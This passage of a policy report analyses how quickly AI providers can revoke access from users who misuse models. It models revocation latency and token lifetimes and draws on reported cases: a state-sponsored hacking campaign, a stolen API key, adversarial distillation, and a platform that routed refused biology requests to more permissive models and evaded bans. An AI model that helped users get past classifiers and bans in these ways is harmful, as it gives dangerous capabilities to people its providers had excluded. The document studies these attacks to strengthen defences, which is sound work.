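Measuring how much the student model improves is far harder. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train the same model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also need the Chinese developer's original model and its private training data. The counts of exchanges are therefore much more reliable than any claim about what a ban a month earlier would have prevented.

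A student model may learn dangerous skills that are not visible in the exchanges it is trained on. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI similarly warns that a model trained on harmless coding help may pick up skills useful for cyberattacks.

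OpenAI tested part of this by training one copy of a student model on the teacher model's exact reasoning and another on what an ordinary user sees, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After the first round of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually performed better. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better with less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of attack skills. The mixed result suggests that ordinary visible answers are useful training material, and a provider cannot hide those from its customers. The study covered coding and cybersecurity, so it supports the claim about biology only indirectly.

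Unlike misuse of a credential, these campaigns used fraudulent accounts and targeted models open to the general public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not generally available. Vetting may have helped, but the restricted models also have far fewer users among whom a distiller could hide.

### Volume and hazard

A short calculation gives an idea of how much text a user could collect before a provider reacts. The number of tokens $N$ that a set of AI agents can write in a day is

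$$N = n \times r \times 86{,}400 \times u$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $r$ is the output speed in tokens per second, 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, and $u$ is the share of the day that each agent spends writing. Speeds vary widely between models, and 80 tokens per second is an assumption. At that speed, a single session that never paused would write about 6.9 million tokens, or 5.2 million words. A hundred agents that each wrote for a quarter of the day, and spent the rest waiting for tools or instructions, would produce about 173 million tokens, or 130 million words.

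Alibaba's campaign provides a rough check on the assumed speed. On its busiest day, there were about 850 exchanges per account. Using Lambert's figures for their length, each account would have handled 8–21 million tokens, equivalent to one to three sessions running nonstop. The assumed speed is therefore at least the right order of magnitude.

A person cannot use text at this rate. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 45 working days to read one day's output from a single session. A training program isn't limited by reading speed, which is why volume matters much more in distillation than in a laboratory. Human users spend most of their time reading and testing, so if a provider revokes access after a week, a user may have read only a small part of what they saved, but they can still read the rest later.

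The amount of text a model produces is a poor measure of hazard because a dangerous answer can be very short. A 3,000-word procedure is about 4,000 tokens, which a model at the assumed speed would write in 50 seconds. Those tokens are less than a thousandth of what the session could produce in a day. The sequence of a protein with 300 building blocks takes only 300 letters. A daily limit low enough to stop either would make the model useless for research.

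A large volume of output may be mostly repetition, error or textbook material. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages for mostly clerical help, while the orthopoxvirus application accounted for about one hour of the traffic a relay carried over several days. An alarm based on volume would flag a genomics laboratory running a legitimate analysis long before it flagged someone who asked a single well-chosen question. Such alarms are still useful against distillers, who need large volumes.

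How dangerous an answer is also depends on who has it, and a provider may not know what a user has already collected elsewhere. A provider that scores each answer separately will tend to miss a long project in which every part looks harmless.

Better models could also let users extract the same amount of knowledge with less time on the model. At the field's typical success rate, a laboratory has to make about seven to ten protein designs for each one that binds to its target, but in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 the figure was a little over two. Binding is just one step towards a working molecule, and these tests had nothing to do with weapons. But if users need fewer rounds of testing and correction, some projects that now take months of access would come closer to needing a single answer, and revoking access would disrupt them less.

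## The delays between misuse and the last provider's refusal

Revocation latency has five stages. The first may begin weeks before the provider suspects misuse, and the user may be able to keep extracting outputs until the last stage ends.

| Stage | Starts when | Ends when | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The user does something that justifies revocation | Someone notices | Dangerous requests that resemble ordinary research |
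| Investigation and decision | Someone notices | The provider decides to revoke | Finding linked accounts and weighing unclear evidence |
| Publication | The provider decides | Other providers can get the decision | Legal review, privacy and the lack of an agreed format |
| Receipt | Other providers can get the decision | Each has read it and matched it to a user | Infrequent checks, and different records for the same person |
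| Enforcement | A provider has matched the decision to a user | It refuses every request from that user | Open sessions, valid tokens and running agents |

For provider $i$, the total delay is

$$L_i = D + I + P + R_i + E_i$$

where the letters stand for the five stages in order. Detection, investigation and publication happen once, but each provider has its own times for receipt and enforcement. The latency for the whole group is the largest $L_i$. The provider that makes the decision can usually refuse the user sooner than the others, because it has no notice to wait for.

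### Detection and investigation

Few public cases have dates for these stages, and the best documented is a hacking campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group posed as security testers and had Claude do 80–90% of the tactical work. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

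These accounts could therefore have survived for at most ten days during the investigation, and some lost access earlier. The time before detection is unknown because Anthropic gives no start date. It says only that the deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a company's database, and a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. An account that stayed active for all ten days could have finished 40 to 120 such jobs one after another. Banning each account as soon as it was identified limited the number of jobs it could finish, although early bans can also warn the rest of a group that someone is investigating.

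The second dated case involves a stolen API key, a code that software sends with each request to identify the customer. Anthropic attributes the theft to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took one victim's AI API keys from its software vendors, then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic gives only the total time, so it is unclear how much of it passed before anybody noticed.

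A key stolen from a vetted laboratory could cause the same problem. The requests would appear to come from a trusted customer for whom the provider had already relaxed its filters, and the laboratory might not know there was a theft to report.

Detection is harder still when the real customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic says its biological safety classifier let through most of the work in two of the five biology cases in its September 2026 report. One researcher built an atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimising them. The other redesigned toxins on a computer and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Both described largely medical aims. The classifier was working as intended, because Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

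Anthropic banned these accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from regions where it does not offer the service. A vetted scientist in a supported country would not break that rule, so the provider would have to decide whether the biological work itself justified revoking access. That decision is much harder and would probably take longer.

Some of the delay depends on how much a provider wants to know before it acts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the steps of the team's work in order: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Attribution means working out who is behind the activity, and the team does it only where the evidence allows. The steps can overlap, as the early bans in the GTG-1002 case show. Always waiting for attribution before banning anyone would let the user keep access for longer. Suspending the account during the investigation avoids most of this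 delay, but it interrupts some innocent researchers.

Sharing information comes last on Anthropic's list, and its public reports appear much later than the bans. Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the campaign, and described its May 2026 biology bans in September. It had privately told authorities and some affected organisations before then, but a provider that relied on the published reports would have learned of the misuse months late.

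### Three ways to spread a revocation

After one party decides to revoke a credential, it can notify the others, let them check the credential's status, or, if it issues short-lived tokens, refuse to renew them. The best-developed examples come from ordinary login systems.

An access token is a digital pass that a user's software receives at login and shows with each request. It is unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model writes. The issuer usually signs the token, so a service can confirm that it is genuine without contacting the issuer. This check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but it does not detect whether the issuer has cancelled the token.

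| Method | Delay before a provider refuses the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed notice | Often minutes | Fails if the notice does not arrive or the provider does not support it |
| Status check | Up to the time between checks | Frequent checks burden the issuer, and an outage can block everyone |
| Short-lived token | Up to the token's remaining life | Users depend on frequent renewals |

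Microsoft's login service, Entra, pushes notices to products such as Exchange Online and Teams so that they reject a user's token before it expires. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, Entra sends a notice when an organisation deletes or disables an account, when somebody changes an account's password or enables multifactor authentication for it, when an administrator revokes its tokens, or when Entra detects a high risk. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

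Without such notices, products keep accepting tokens until they expire, which by default takes an hour. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, its service for software developers, gives the example of a deleted account that may keep working for up to an hour.

Microsoft found that shortening the life of its tokens made its products less pleasant and less reliable to use without eliminating the risk. After introducing notices, it lengthened token life instead, to as much as 28 hours in these sessions. Microsoft says this does not weaken security, because the notices end access when necessary. That is reasonable as long as the notices arrive, but if one doesn't, the user may keep access for a day longer than under the old system. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also cautions that longer token lifetimes aren't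 necessarily good.

The 15-minute figure has several exceptions. If an administrator removes someone from a group, the change can take up to a day to reach every product, unless the administrator also revokes that person's sessions. Guest accounts do not get near-immediate revocation, which could matter to a laboratory that gives them to visiting collaborators. A person editing a shared document may also keep access until they close it.

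Independent testing of these delays is limited. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes work by Fabian Bader, who measured revocation times in 15 scenarios. Some tokens outside the new system also stopped working early, such as after someone disabled the account. Adding a new login method did not always trigger a notice. Bader ran only one series of measurements, so his results cannot show how much the delays vary.

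Microsoft controls both ends of this system, whereas AI providers would need a common format to send notices to one another. The OpenID Foundation's members approved one on 2 September 2025, in three final specifications from its *Shared Signals Working Group*. According to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*, the Shared Signals Framework delivers security notices between systems. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about login sessions, and the third specification, RISC, covers changes to the security of an account.

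*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the notices that matter most here. They report that a session has ended, that someone has revoked a credential, or that a user's risk has risen to medium or high. They apply to "human or robotic users", which could include AI agents. Each notice contains the time when the sender issued it and can also give the time of the event, so a receiver could measure part of the delay. Because the reason for the revocation is optional, an AI provider might learn that a biologist had lost access elsewhere but not whether the cause was a forgotten password or a dangerous experiment.

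Notices in a common format can still arrive late. Slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, show that the framework allows both push and poll delivery. With polling, a notice waits until the receiver checks for it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for several kinds of notice, but products do not have to support every kind, so two providers could both follow the profile and still be unable to exchange a particular warning.

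Other standards fill smaller gaps. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, describes a single request for a login service to revoke a named user's tokens. A specification from the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards, lets devices with long-lived tokens check or subscribe to a list of revoked tokens. This helps devices that are only sometimes online, but a device that is offline when the issuer revokes its token cannot receive notice of the revocation until it reconnects.

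**Status checks.** The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) has built something close to a shared research credential. Its Passports let researchers use approvals from one organisation to access genomic data held by another. After a committee approves a researcher, an issuer records the approval in a signed digital statement called a visa. A broker confirms the researcher's identity and bundles the visas into a passport, which the organisation holding the data checks before granting access.

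GA4GH's *AAI OpenID Connect Profile* has two kinds of visa. With the older kind, the data holder must reject a visa that is more than an hour old unless a check confirms it is still valid. The data holder must not check more than once an hour, so a researcher could keep access for about an hour after revocation. The newer kind, which GA4GH prefers, need not have a revocation process. GA4GH proposes to remove the older kind in a future version.

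According to GA4GH's *AAI FAQ*, data holders in the original design contacted the broker to get a researcher's current visas. In the preferred design, the researcher's software presents a signed passport instead. The data holder has fewer parties to contact but loses a chance to learn about a revocation.

Under the GA4GH Passport specification, access does not necessarily end when a visa expires. The data holder must not grant new access after that date, and may start to remove existing access at any time shortly afterwards. The organisation behind an approval can also make it last a very long time, though the visa issuer may choose an earlier expiry date. An AI provider that copied this design unchanged could recognise vetted researchers well but would have a poor way to remove them.

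**Short-lived tokens.** With these, the issuer does not need to reach the other providers at all, because it only has to refuse the next renewal. Hardt, Ardizzione and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, suggest suitable periods for research infrastructures:

| Type of token | Default life | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|
| Access token that services check without contacting the issuer | 1 hour | 6 hours |
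| Access token that services must check with the issuer | 1 hour | 25 hours |
| Refresh token, which obtains new access tokens | 30 days | 400 days |

Hardt and colleagues treat the first type as impossible to revoke in practice, and chose the six-hour maximum to match typical incident response times. The second type can last longer because a service detects a revocation when it checks. Refresh tokens last much longer than either type, so short-lived access tokens help only if the issuer also cancels the refresh token.

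These are recommendations, and organisations may do better or worse. They also don't cover cases in which a user passes authority through several steps. This often happens in automated work, and would often happen with AI agents that start other agents and work for days.

### Open sessions and running agents

After a provider blocks an account from logging in, work that the account started earlier can continue. An agent may have its own API key, or may have started other agents with keys of their own. Some systems check permission when a job begins and don't check again while it runs. To complete enforcement, the provider has to find all of these agents and jobs and refuse their requests.

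An agent can make many requests during even a short delay. At its peak, GTG-1002's campaign made several requests per second. At two per second, an agent would make 1,800 requests during the 15 minutes that Microsoft allows for a notice to arrive.

Providers of hosted models can limit this delay by checking a list of blocked customers before each answer, whatever the age of the user's token. An agent's other software may keep running on a blocked customer's machines, but it can no longer get instructions from the model. A provider can therefore enforce its own bans much more easily than a decision that has to reach it from outside.

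### Why the slowest provider sets the result

Suppose eight providers accept the same credential, and each gives the user a token that lasts 24 hours, without rechecking the credential during that time. The user holds a token from each provider, and the tokens' ages are random and independent when the issuer revokes the credential. Each token has 12 hours left on average, but the user can still access at least one provider until the last token expires.

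The chance that a single token has expired within $x$ hours is $x/24$, so the chance that all eight have is $(x/24)^8$. The average life of the last token is therefore

$$\int_0^{24}\left(1-\left(\frac{x}{24}\right)^8\right)dx = 24 \times \frac{8}{9} \approx 21.3 \text{ hours}$$

There is a 77% chance that at least one token lasts more than 20 hours.

| Arrangement | Average time until the last token expires |
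|---|---|
| One provider with 24-hour tokens | 12 hours |
| Eight providers with 24-hour tokens | 21.3 hours |
| Seven with 1-hour tokens, one with 24-hour tokens | 12 hours |
| Eight providers with 1-hour tokens | 53 minutes |

If seven of the eight providers switch to one-hour tokens, the average falls only to 12 hours, because the remaining provider accounts for almost all of the delay. Once that provider switches too, the average drops below an hour. The same happens with pushed notices when seven providers act on them within minutes and the eighth ignores them.

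The assumption that token ages are random does not always hold. Someone who logs in to all eight providers at the same time each morning has tokens of the same age, and the average delay falls to 12 hours. A user who expects to lose access could renew every token just beforehand and keep access for nearly the full 24 hours. The calculation also assumes that all eight providers take part. A provider outside the arrangement has no reason to refuse the user when the credential ends, so its delay has no upper limit.

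Token lifetimes are easier to measure than the earlier stages, but they may not account for most of the delay. The average of 21.3 hours is less than a tenth of the ten days that Anthropic spent investigating GTG-1002, and about 4% of the three weeks for which criminals used the stolen API key. Two hacking cases cannot establish what is typical for biology, but they suggest that shortening token lifetimes from 24 hours to one would make little difference to a provider that still takes weeks to notice misuse.

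### The chikungunya case

A quick ban may also fail to keep someone out. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters a virus to give it new or stronger properties, and were interested in how well the virus spreads and how it evades the immune system. As with the bird flu research, the work could help protect people or make a virus more dangerous.

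The application suggested that civilian researchers were running the project, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked all the exchanges connected with the request, but this combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate. Anthropic found a platform through which dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries used AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

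Anthropic finished its investigation the same month. It banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that had supplied access, and shared its findings with affected AI laboratories and government authorities.

The platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform again, and its customers could still reach Claude. The operator also changed the service to send biology requests to other, more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It says it is still banning related accounts as it finds them.

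Most of the stages a provider controls went fairly well. The classifier caught the first known request before Claude could answer, and the investigation took weeks at most. Sharing the findings gave other laboratories a chance to act, though their response is unknown. After the bans, the researchers still had access to Claude for editing and to other models for the biology Claude would have refused.

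It is less clear how much harm this caused, since editing a paper is very different from helping to design an experiment. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reported for the New York Times that the company also does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, described the cases as state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. He called for providers to limit such capable tools to trusted researchers. The published evidence supports concern about the work and the military link, but does not establish that a weapons programme exists.

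### Revoking a credential and excluding a person

Revoking a credential stops it from working, but to exclude the person who held it, a provider also has to recognise them when they return through a new account, a new employer or a colleague's login. The May bans blocked the accounts Anthropic had found but did not exclude the people who used them.

The platform had many customers, so a ban on one of its accounts could cut off dozens of researchers without revealing who they were. A ban can also fail when the provider knows who the person is. A banned scientist can ask a colleague to submit a question, much as Khan turned to former colleagues after he lost access to the centrifuge project.

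Credential systems may also make it harder to recognise someone, often for good reasons. GA4GH notes that a login service may give the same researcher a different identifier at each organisation, which prevents those organisations from combining their records of the person's activity. If a notice contains only one of these identifiers, another provider may be unable to tell whom it refers to. GA4GH uses a special visa to link identities that belong to the same person, but a trusted issuer must first know that they belong together. Some of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's example notices identify a user by email address, and another provider would not recognise someone from such a notice if they had registered there with a different address.

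Someone removed from a vetted programme may need only a new email address to open an ordinary account, but they would have to pass vetting again to regain access to restricted biology. If the provider checks identity documents and confirms the applicant's position with their institution, it has a fair chance of recognising someone it has already removed. That person could still use the public version of the same model unless the provider banned them from that too. Checks that reliably connect a person's accounts across providers would also make a mistaken revocation by one provider affect their access at others.

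### What providers tell one another

Anthropic seems to share findings with other AI laboratories case by case. In April 2026, it investigated a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps with AI personas posing as real people. Anthropic found that Claude wrote the personas' messages, while models from other companies suggested replies for human workers and created images. It passed the details directly to the other providers, which may not have been able to recognise the deception from their own records because each saw only part of the operation.

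The main standing arrangement for sharing information is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, and according to its *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named six member firms in June testimony: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, any Chinese developer, or the universities and smaller companies that host specialised biology tools.

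The agreement could cover some revocations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or to manipulate them, and members may share information about the people suspected of making them. The operator of the chikungunya platform would fit this description. A vetted scientist who misuses a legitimate account might not, because the provider had authorised that access. Capabilities of concern include help with biological weapons, but that category covers what models can do, not who has lost access to them.

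The Forum reports that its members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. This information can help another provider improve its filters, but it does not identify particular people whose accounts the provider should close.

Part of the delay may have legal causes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information. A company that wrongly tells its competitors that a scientist is dangerous could damage that person's career, so it has reason to wait until it is sure or to say nothing.

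Revocation notices also need to reach other providers faster than most information that companies share. Slides on the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguish reporting an incident to authorities afterward from containing it, which happens in real time and involves the affected parties. A notice that another provider should refuse a user is part of containment. AI companies could send one within minutes using a format in OpenID's existing standards, but they would first have to agree on whom to name, what evidence to require and whether the recipient has to act.

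## How long propagation may safely take

How long a revocation notice can safely take to reach every provider depends on how quickly the user is getting what they want and how much they already have when the first provider decides to act. Even a few minutes can be too long with one user, while a day's delay may do little harm with another.

### A simple model of exposure

The model here is an original illustration, and its rates are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that a malicious user wants one decisive output, such as a complete working design. While they have access, they obtain it at a constant rate $h$, so the average wait is $1/h$. With a constant rate, a user who has failed for nine days is no closer to success than on the first day. Let $D$ be the delay between the user's first attempt and the decision to revoke, and $P$ the propagation time. The chance that the user succeeds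 before access ends is

$$1 - e^{-h(D+P)}$$

Propagation adds this much to the chance:

$$e^{-hD}\left(1 - e^{-hP}\right)$$

The first factor is the chance that the user still lacks the output when the provider decides to revoke. The part in brackets is the chance that such a user obtains it during propagation.

If a user needs ten days on average to obtain an output and a provider takes ten days to decide, the user has a 63% chance of obtaining it before the decision. One day of propagation adds 3.5 percentage points. The other providers must refuse the user within about 6.6 hours to keep the increase under one point.

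Now suppose that a user needs only an hour on average, about as long as one of Anthropic's users needed to obtain a complete grant application. The provider decides to revoke access before this user starts, perhaps because it has found a false statement in their application for access. The user has nothing yet, so all the risk comes from the propagation delay, and the same one-point limit allows only about 36 seconds. Few systems are that fast. OpenAI warns that access changes in the API for Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity, can take up to 15 minutes to propagate. A 15-minute delay would give this user a 22% chance of success.

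The one-point limit is arbitrary. A provider might set a higher limit for an output that could cause minor damage and a much lower one for an output that could help start an epidemic.

### Why late detection makes propagation look cheap

The 6.6 hours in the ten-day case look generous only because the provider was slow to decide. If it decides sooner, the same day of propagation adds more risk:

| Delay before the decision | Chance the user already has the output | Added by one day of propagation | Propagation time that adds one point |
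|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.5 points | 2.4 hours |
| 2 days | 18% | 7.8 points | 2.9 hours |
| 10 days | 63% | 3.5 points | 6.6 hours |
| 20 days | 86% | 1.3 points | 18 hours |
| 30 days | 95% | 0.5 points | 2.2 days |

Poor detection can make propagation look good enough to a provider that looks only at the two right-hand columns. In the one-hour case, if the provider needs five hours to decide, there is a 99% chance that the user already has the output, and even an unlimited propagation delay would raise that chance by less than one percentage point.

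If the user does not yet have the output, there is a 9.5% risk in the ten-day case that they will get it during a day of propagation, however long the decision took. A provider should use this figure when it can tell from its logs that the user has not got far, for example because a classifier blocked every serious request. To keep the risk under 1%, propagation can take at most 2.4 hours in this case, or in general about one-hundredth of the average time the user needs to get the output.

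The total risk depends only on the sum of $D$ and $P$, so saving a day in detection reduces it as much as saving a day in propagation. A provider should start with whichever is easier to shorten. But if it cuts the time before the decision from ten days to two, a day of propagation then adds more than twice as much risk as before, and a delay that was tolerable may no longer be.

### Projects with several steps

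A constant rate suits a search for one lucky answer better than it suits a research project. Suppose instead that nobody could finish the work in under 14 days. If the provider decides to revoke access on day 10, propagation can take four days without adding risk. If it decides on day 14, the next day may be the most dangerous.

A more realistic project has several steps that the user must finish in order. Take four steps that last 2.5 days each on average, so that the whole project still averages ten days:

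| | One step of 10 days on average | Four steps of 2.5 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| Added by one day of propagation if the provider decides at the start | 9.5 points | 0.08 points |
| Added by one day of propagation if the provider decides on day 10 | 3.5 points | 7.4 points |

When there are four steps, early revocation leaves plenty of time for propagation because the user has hardly begun. By day 10, a user who has not finished is probably close, with about a 17% chance of finishing during the next day. The usual reason for accepting slow propagation after a late decision is that the harm has probably happened already, but that reason is much weaker here.

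A provider rarely knows when such a project began. The user may have taken the first steps with another model, from published papers or under an earlier account. Relying on the safe period at the start would be unwise without good evidence of how far the user has got.

### Several providers at once

A user with software agents may pursue the same goal at several providers in parallel. Suppose the provider that made the decision refuses the user at once, and three others take a day each. The user then gets three days' worth of attempts in one day, which raises their chance of success from 9.5% to 26% if they do not already have the output.

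Revocation latency depends only on the slowest provider, but when a user uses several models at once, every slow provider adds to the risk. Someone who reads every answer and can use only one model at a time gains little from the extra accounts, so the risk they pose depends mainly on when the last provider revokes access.

The 26% figure assumes that each provider's model gives the user an independent chance. Models may fail at the same tasks, which would lower the figure. If one model is much better than the others or has weaker filters, a delay at that provider would matter most.

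### When the user knows that access is ending

A user who loses access at one provider may guess that the others will follow. If they then work five times as fast, one day of propagation in the ten-day case adds 14.5 points instead of 3.5, and each point takes 1.3 hours instead of 6.6. If laboratory tests limit how fast the user can work, extra hours with a model may not help much, although the user can still ask in advance for everything they expect to need.

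The closest evidence on how people behave when their access is about to end comes from employees who stole from their employers. The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has collected hundreds of cases in which insiders (employees, contractors and other business partners with authorised access) harmed an organisation. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) examined 50 thefts of intellectual property. Engineers and scientists committed 44% of them. The methods were ordinary. Work email was involved in 30% of the cases, removable media such as memory sticks in 30%, and remote access to the network in 28%.

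In a paper from the same programme, *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, Hanley and Mundie advised employers to watch people more closely as they leave. In a later study, *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) report that in more than half of 48 cases, the thief took material within 30 days of leaving.

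For a finer estimate, the researchers used the 26 of 93 cases in their database that had exact dates for both the last theft and the departure. They fitted a geometric distribution, the day-by-day version of a constant rate, and drew 1,000 simulated datasets from it. About 70% of last thefts fell within the final 60 days of employment, and slightly more than 30% within the final three weeks.

The 70% is therefore a modelled figure, and the model fitted poorly. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical test found a significant difference between the real dates and the fitted curve. All the cases had reached US courts, and such cases may be unusual. Hanley and colleagues cite a survey in which organisations said they dealt with 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police.

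The figures also do not prove that people steal more often as their departure approaches. Someone who took files every few weeks throughout their employment would also have last stolen files shortly before leaving. The researchers would have had to compare the final weeks with earlier ones to show an increase.

The study also does not separate people who resigned from people who were dismissed. People who resign choose the date and can prepare for it, but a user whose access is revoked may not know until a provider first refuses a request. If they still have accounts with other providers, the time before those are revoked too is rather like a notice period. The CERT cases make it plausible that some users would take what they can in that time, but they don't show how many would, or whether five times the normal pace is a sensible assumption.

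Providers could avoid giving this warning by agreeing to all refuse the user at the same time, say an hour later. In the ten-day case, a user who suspects nothing has a 0.4% chance of obtaining the output during that hour. A user who has lost one account and is working five times as fast elsewhere has a 2.1% chance. Waiting is a bad idea if the first provider has by far the best model, because the user keeps access to it for another hour. It is even worse if the user needs only an hour on average, because they would have a 63% chance of obtaining the output during the wait.

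CERT advises employers to keep records long enough to review a departing employee's recent activity, even if the person leaves immediately. Similarly, an AI provider that receives a revocation notice could check the user's requests from the previous few weeks as well as refusing new ones. The earlier requests might show that the user had already obtained the output or had other accounts.

### The Daybreak Blue removals

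Fast revocation also stops innocent people quickly. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted cybersecurity specialists looser filters, much as the biology programmes do for life scientists. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), OpenAI added two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders, who can use it to scan their code for weaknesses, test repairs and analyse malicious software. Daybreak Red covers more advanced work, such as checking whether an attacker could exploit a newly found flaw.

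On 19 August, people who had passed OpenAI's checks found that their Blue access had disappeared. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several said they had received no warning and that the website asked them to restart verification. A reply on OpenAI's behalf blamed a technical issue affecting a limited set of users and told them to look for an email about verifying again.

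OpenAI later said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. "This was our error," the company wrote. It is unclear from this explanation whether OpenAI had wrongly approved these users or wrongly removed them, but it attributed the removals to its own fault, not to misuse.

Some users who lost access reported trouble regaining it. OpenAI reviews new applications under its current requirements, and reapplying does not guarantee approval. Some users on the forum said that they passed the identity checks but their applications still failed, and that the site blocked them from trying again after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user describes having approved access for more than a month, losing it because of the fault, and then being told they were ineligible. According to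 this user, support staff confirmed the fault but could not restore the earlier approval. These are the users' own accounts, and nobody has published how many people lost access or how many regained it.

The damage was limited to one programme at one company. People who lost Blue could still use ordinary ChatGPT, and OpenAI says that losing this kind of access does not delete existing chats. Specialists could also apply to another provider, which had no reason to suspect them.

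A shared credential would remove that last protection. If eight providers accepted it, a fault that wrongly revoked 100 credentials could lead to 800 refusals within minutes, before the first complaint reached anyone who could stop it. With slower propagation, somebody might notice the mistake while most providers still accepted the credentials. The issuer could send a correction as quickly as the revocation, but each provider would have to restore the users, and one that had tightened its rules in the meantime might require new applications.

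If an issuer suddenly revokes hundreds of unrelated credentials for the same reason, providers could limit such errors by asking for confirmation before acting. The confirmation would have to come quickly, because a large batch can be genuine, as when Anthropic closed the accounts behind the platform that served dozens of life scientists.

### Holding first and deciding later

Suspending a suspected user's access during the investigation can prevent far more harm than faster propagation. Suppose that in the ten-day case a provider becomes suspicious on day 2 and finishes its investigation on day 10. Suspending access on day 2 lowers the chance that the user obtains the output before the decision from 63% to 18%. This 45-point reduction is about 13 times what the provider would achieve by eliminating a full day of propagation.

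This assumes that the user has no access elsewhere. If other providers keep serving them, the hold acts as a warning.

How much suspicion justifies a hold depends on what it costs an innocent user. Let $p$ be the chance that the user is malicious, $s$ the chance that the hold prevents them from succeeding, $H$ the harm they would do, and $C$ the cost to an innocent user. A hold is worthwhile when

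$$p\,s\,H > (1-p)\,C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+sH}$$

Harm and cost can both be measured in lost days of research. Suppose a one-day hold prevents a 9.5% chance of success. If the harm is equivalent to 100 lost days, the provider should be about 10% sure before it acts. If the harm is equivalent to 10,000 days, a suspicion of 0.1% is enough, but 999 of every 1,000 people under that level of suspicion would be innocent. The formula is better for comparing tiers than for deciding an individual case, because nobody can put an exact value on the harm. An innocent researcher could lose months of work to a final revocation, which makes $C$, and so the required suspicion, much higher.

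OpenAI already uses temporary holds for its most capable cybersecurity models. Its *Cybersecurity checks* explains that automated systems look for suspicious activity and that the company may temporarily limit access when that activity passes certain thresholds. OpenAI concedes that the systems sometimes flag legitimate work. A customer who thinks a hold is mistaken can ask to have access restored before a seven-day period ends.

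A seven-day hold would not always be long enough. Anthropic needed ten days to work out the extent of the GTG-1002 hacking campaign. On the ten-day assumption, a suspect who regained access after seven days of such an investigation would have a 26% chance of obtaining the output in the remaining three. A provider therefore needs to be able to renew a hold, preferably with a second person's approval so that holds do not become permanent without a decision.

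The hold should also affect as few people as possible. If a customer organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only one user. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. For a laboratory of 200 people, a one-day hold would then lose about 200 person-days instead of one, and the suspicion needed to justify it in the 10,000-day example would rise from 0.1% to about 21%. A provider could therefore hesitate to act on a suspicion that would be strong enough to suspend one user.

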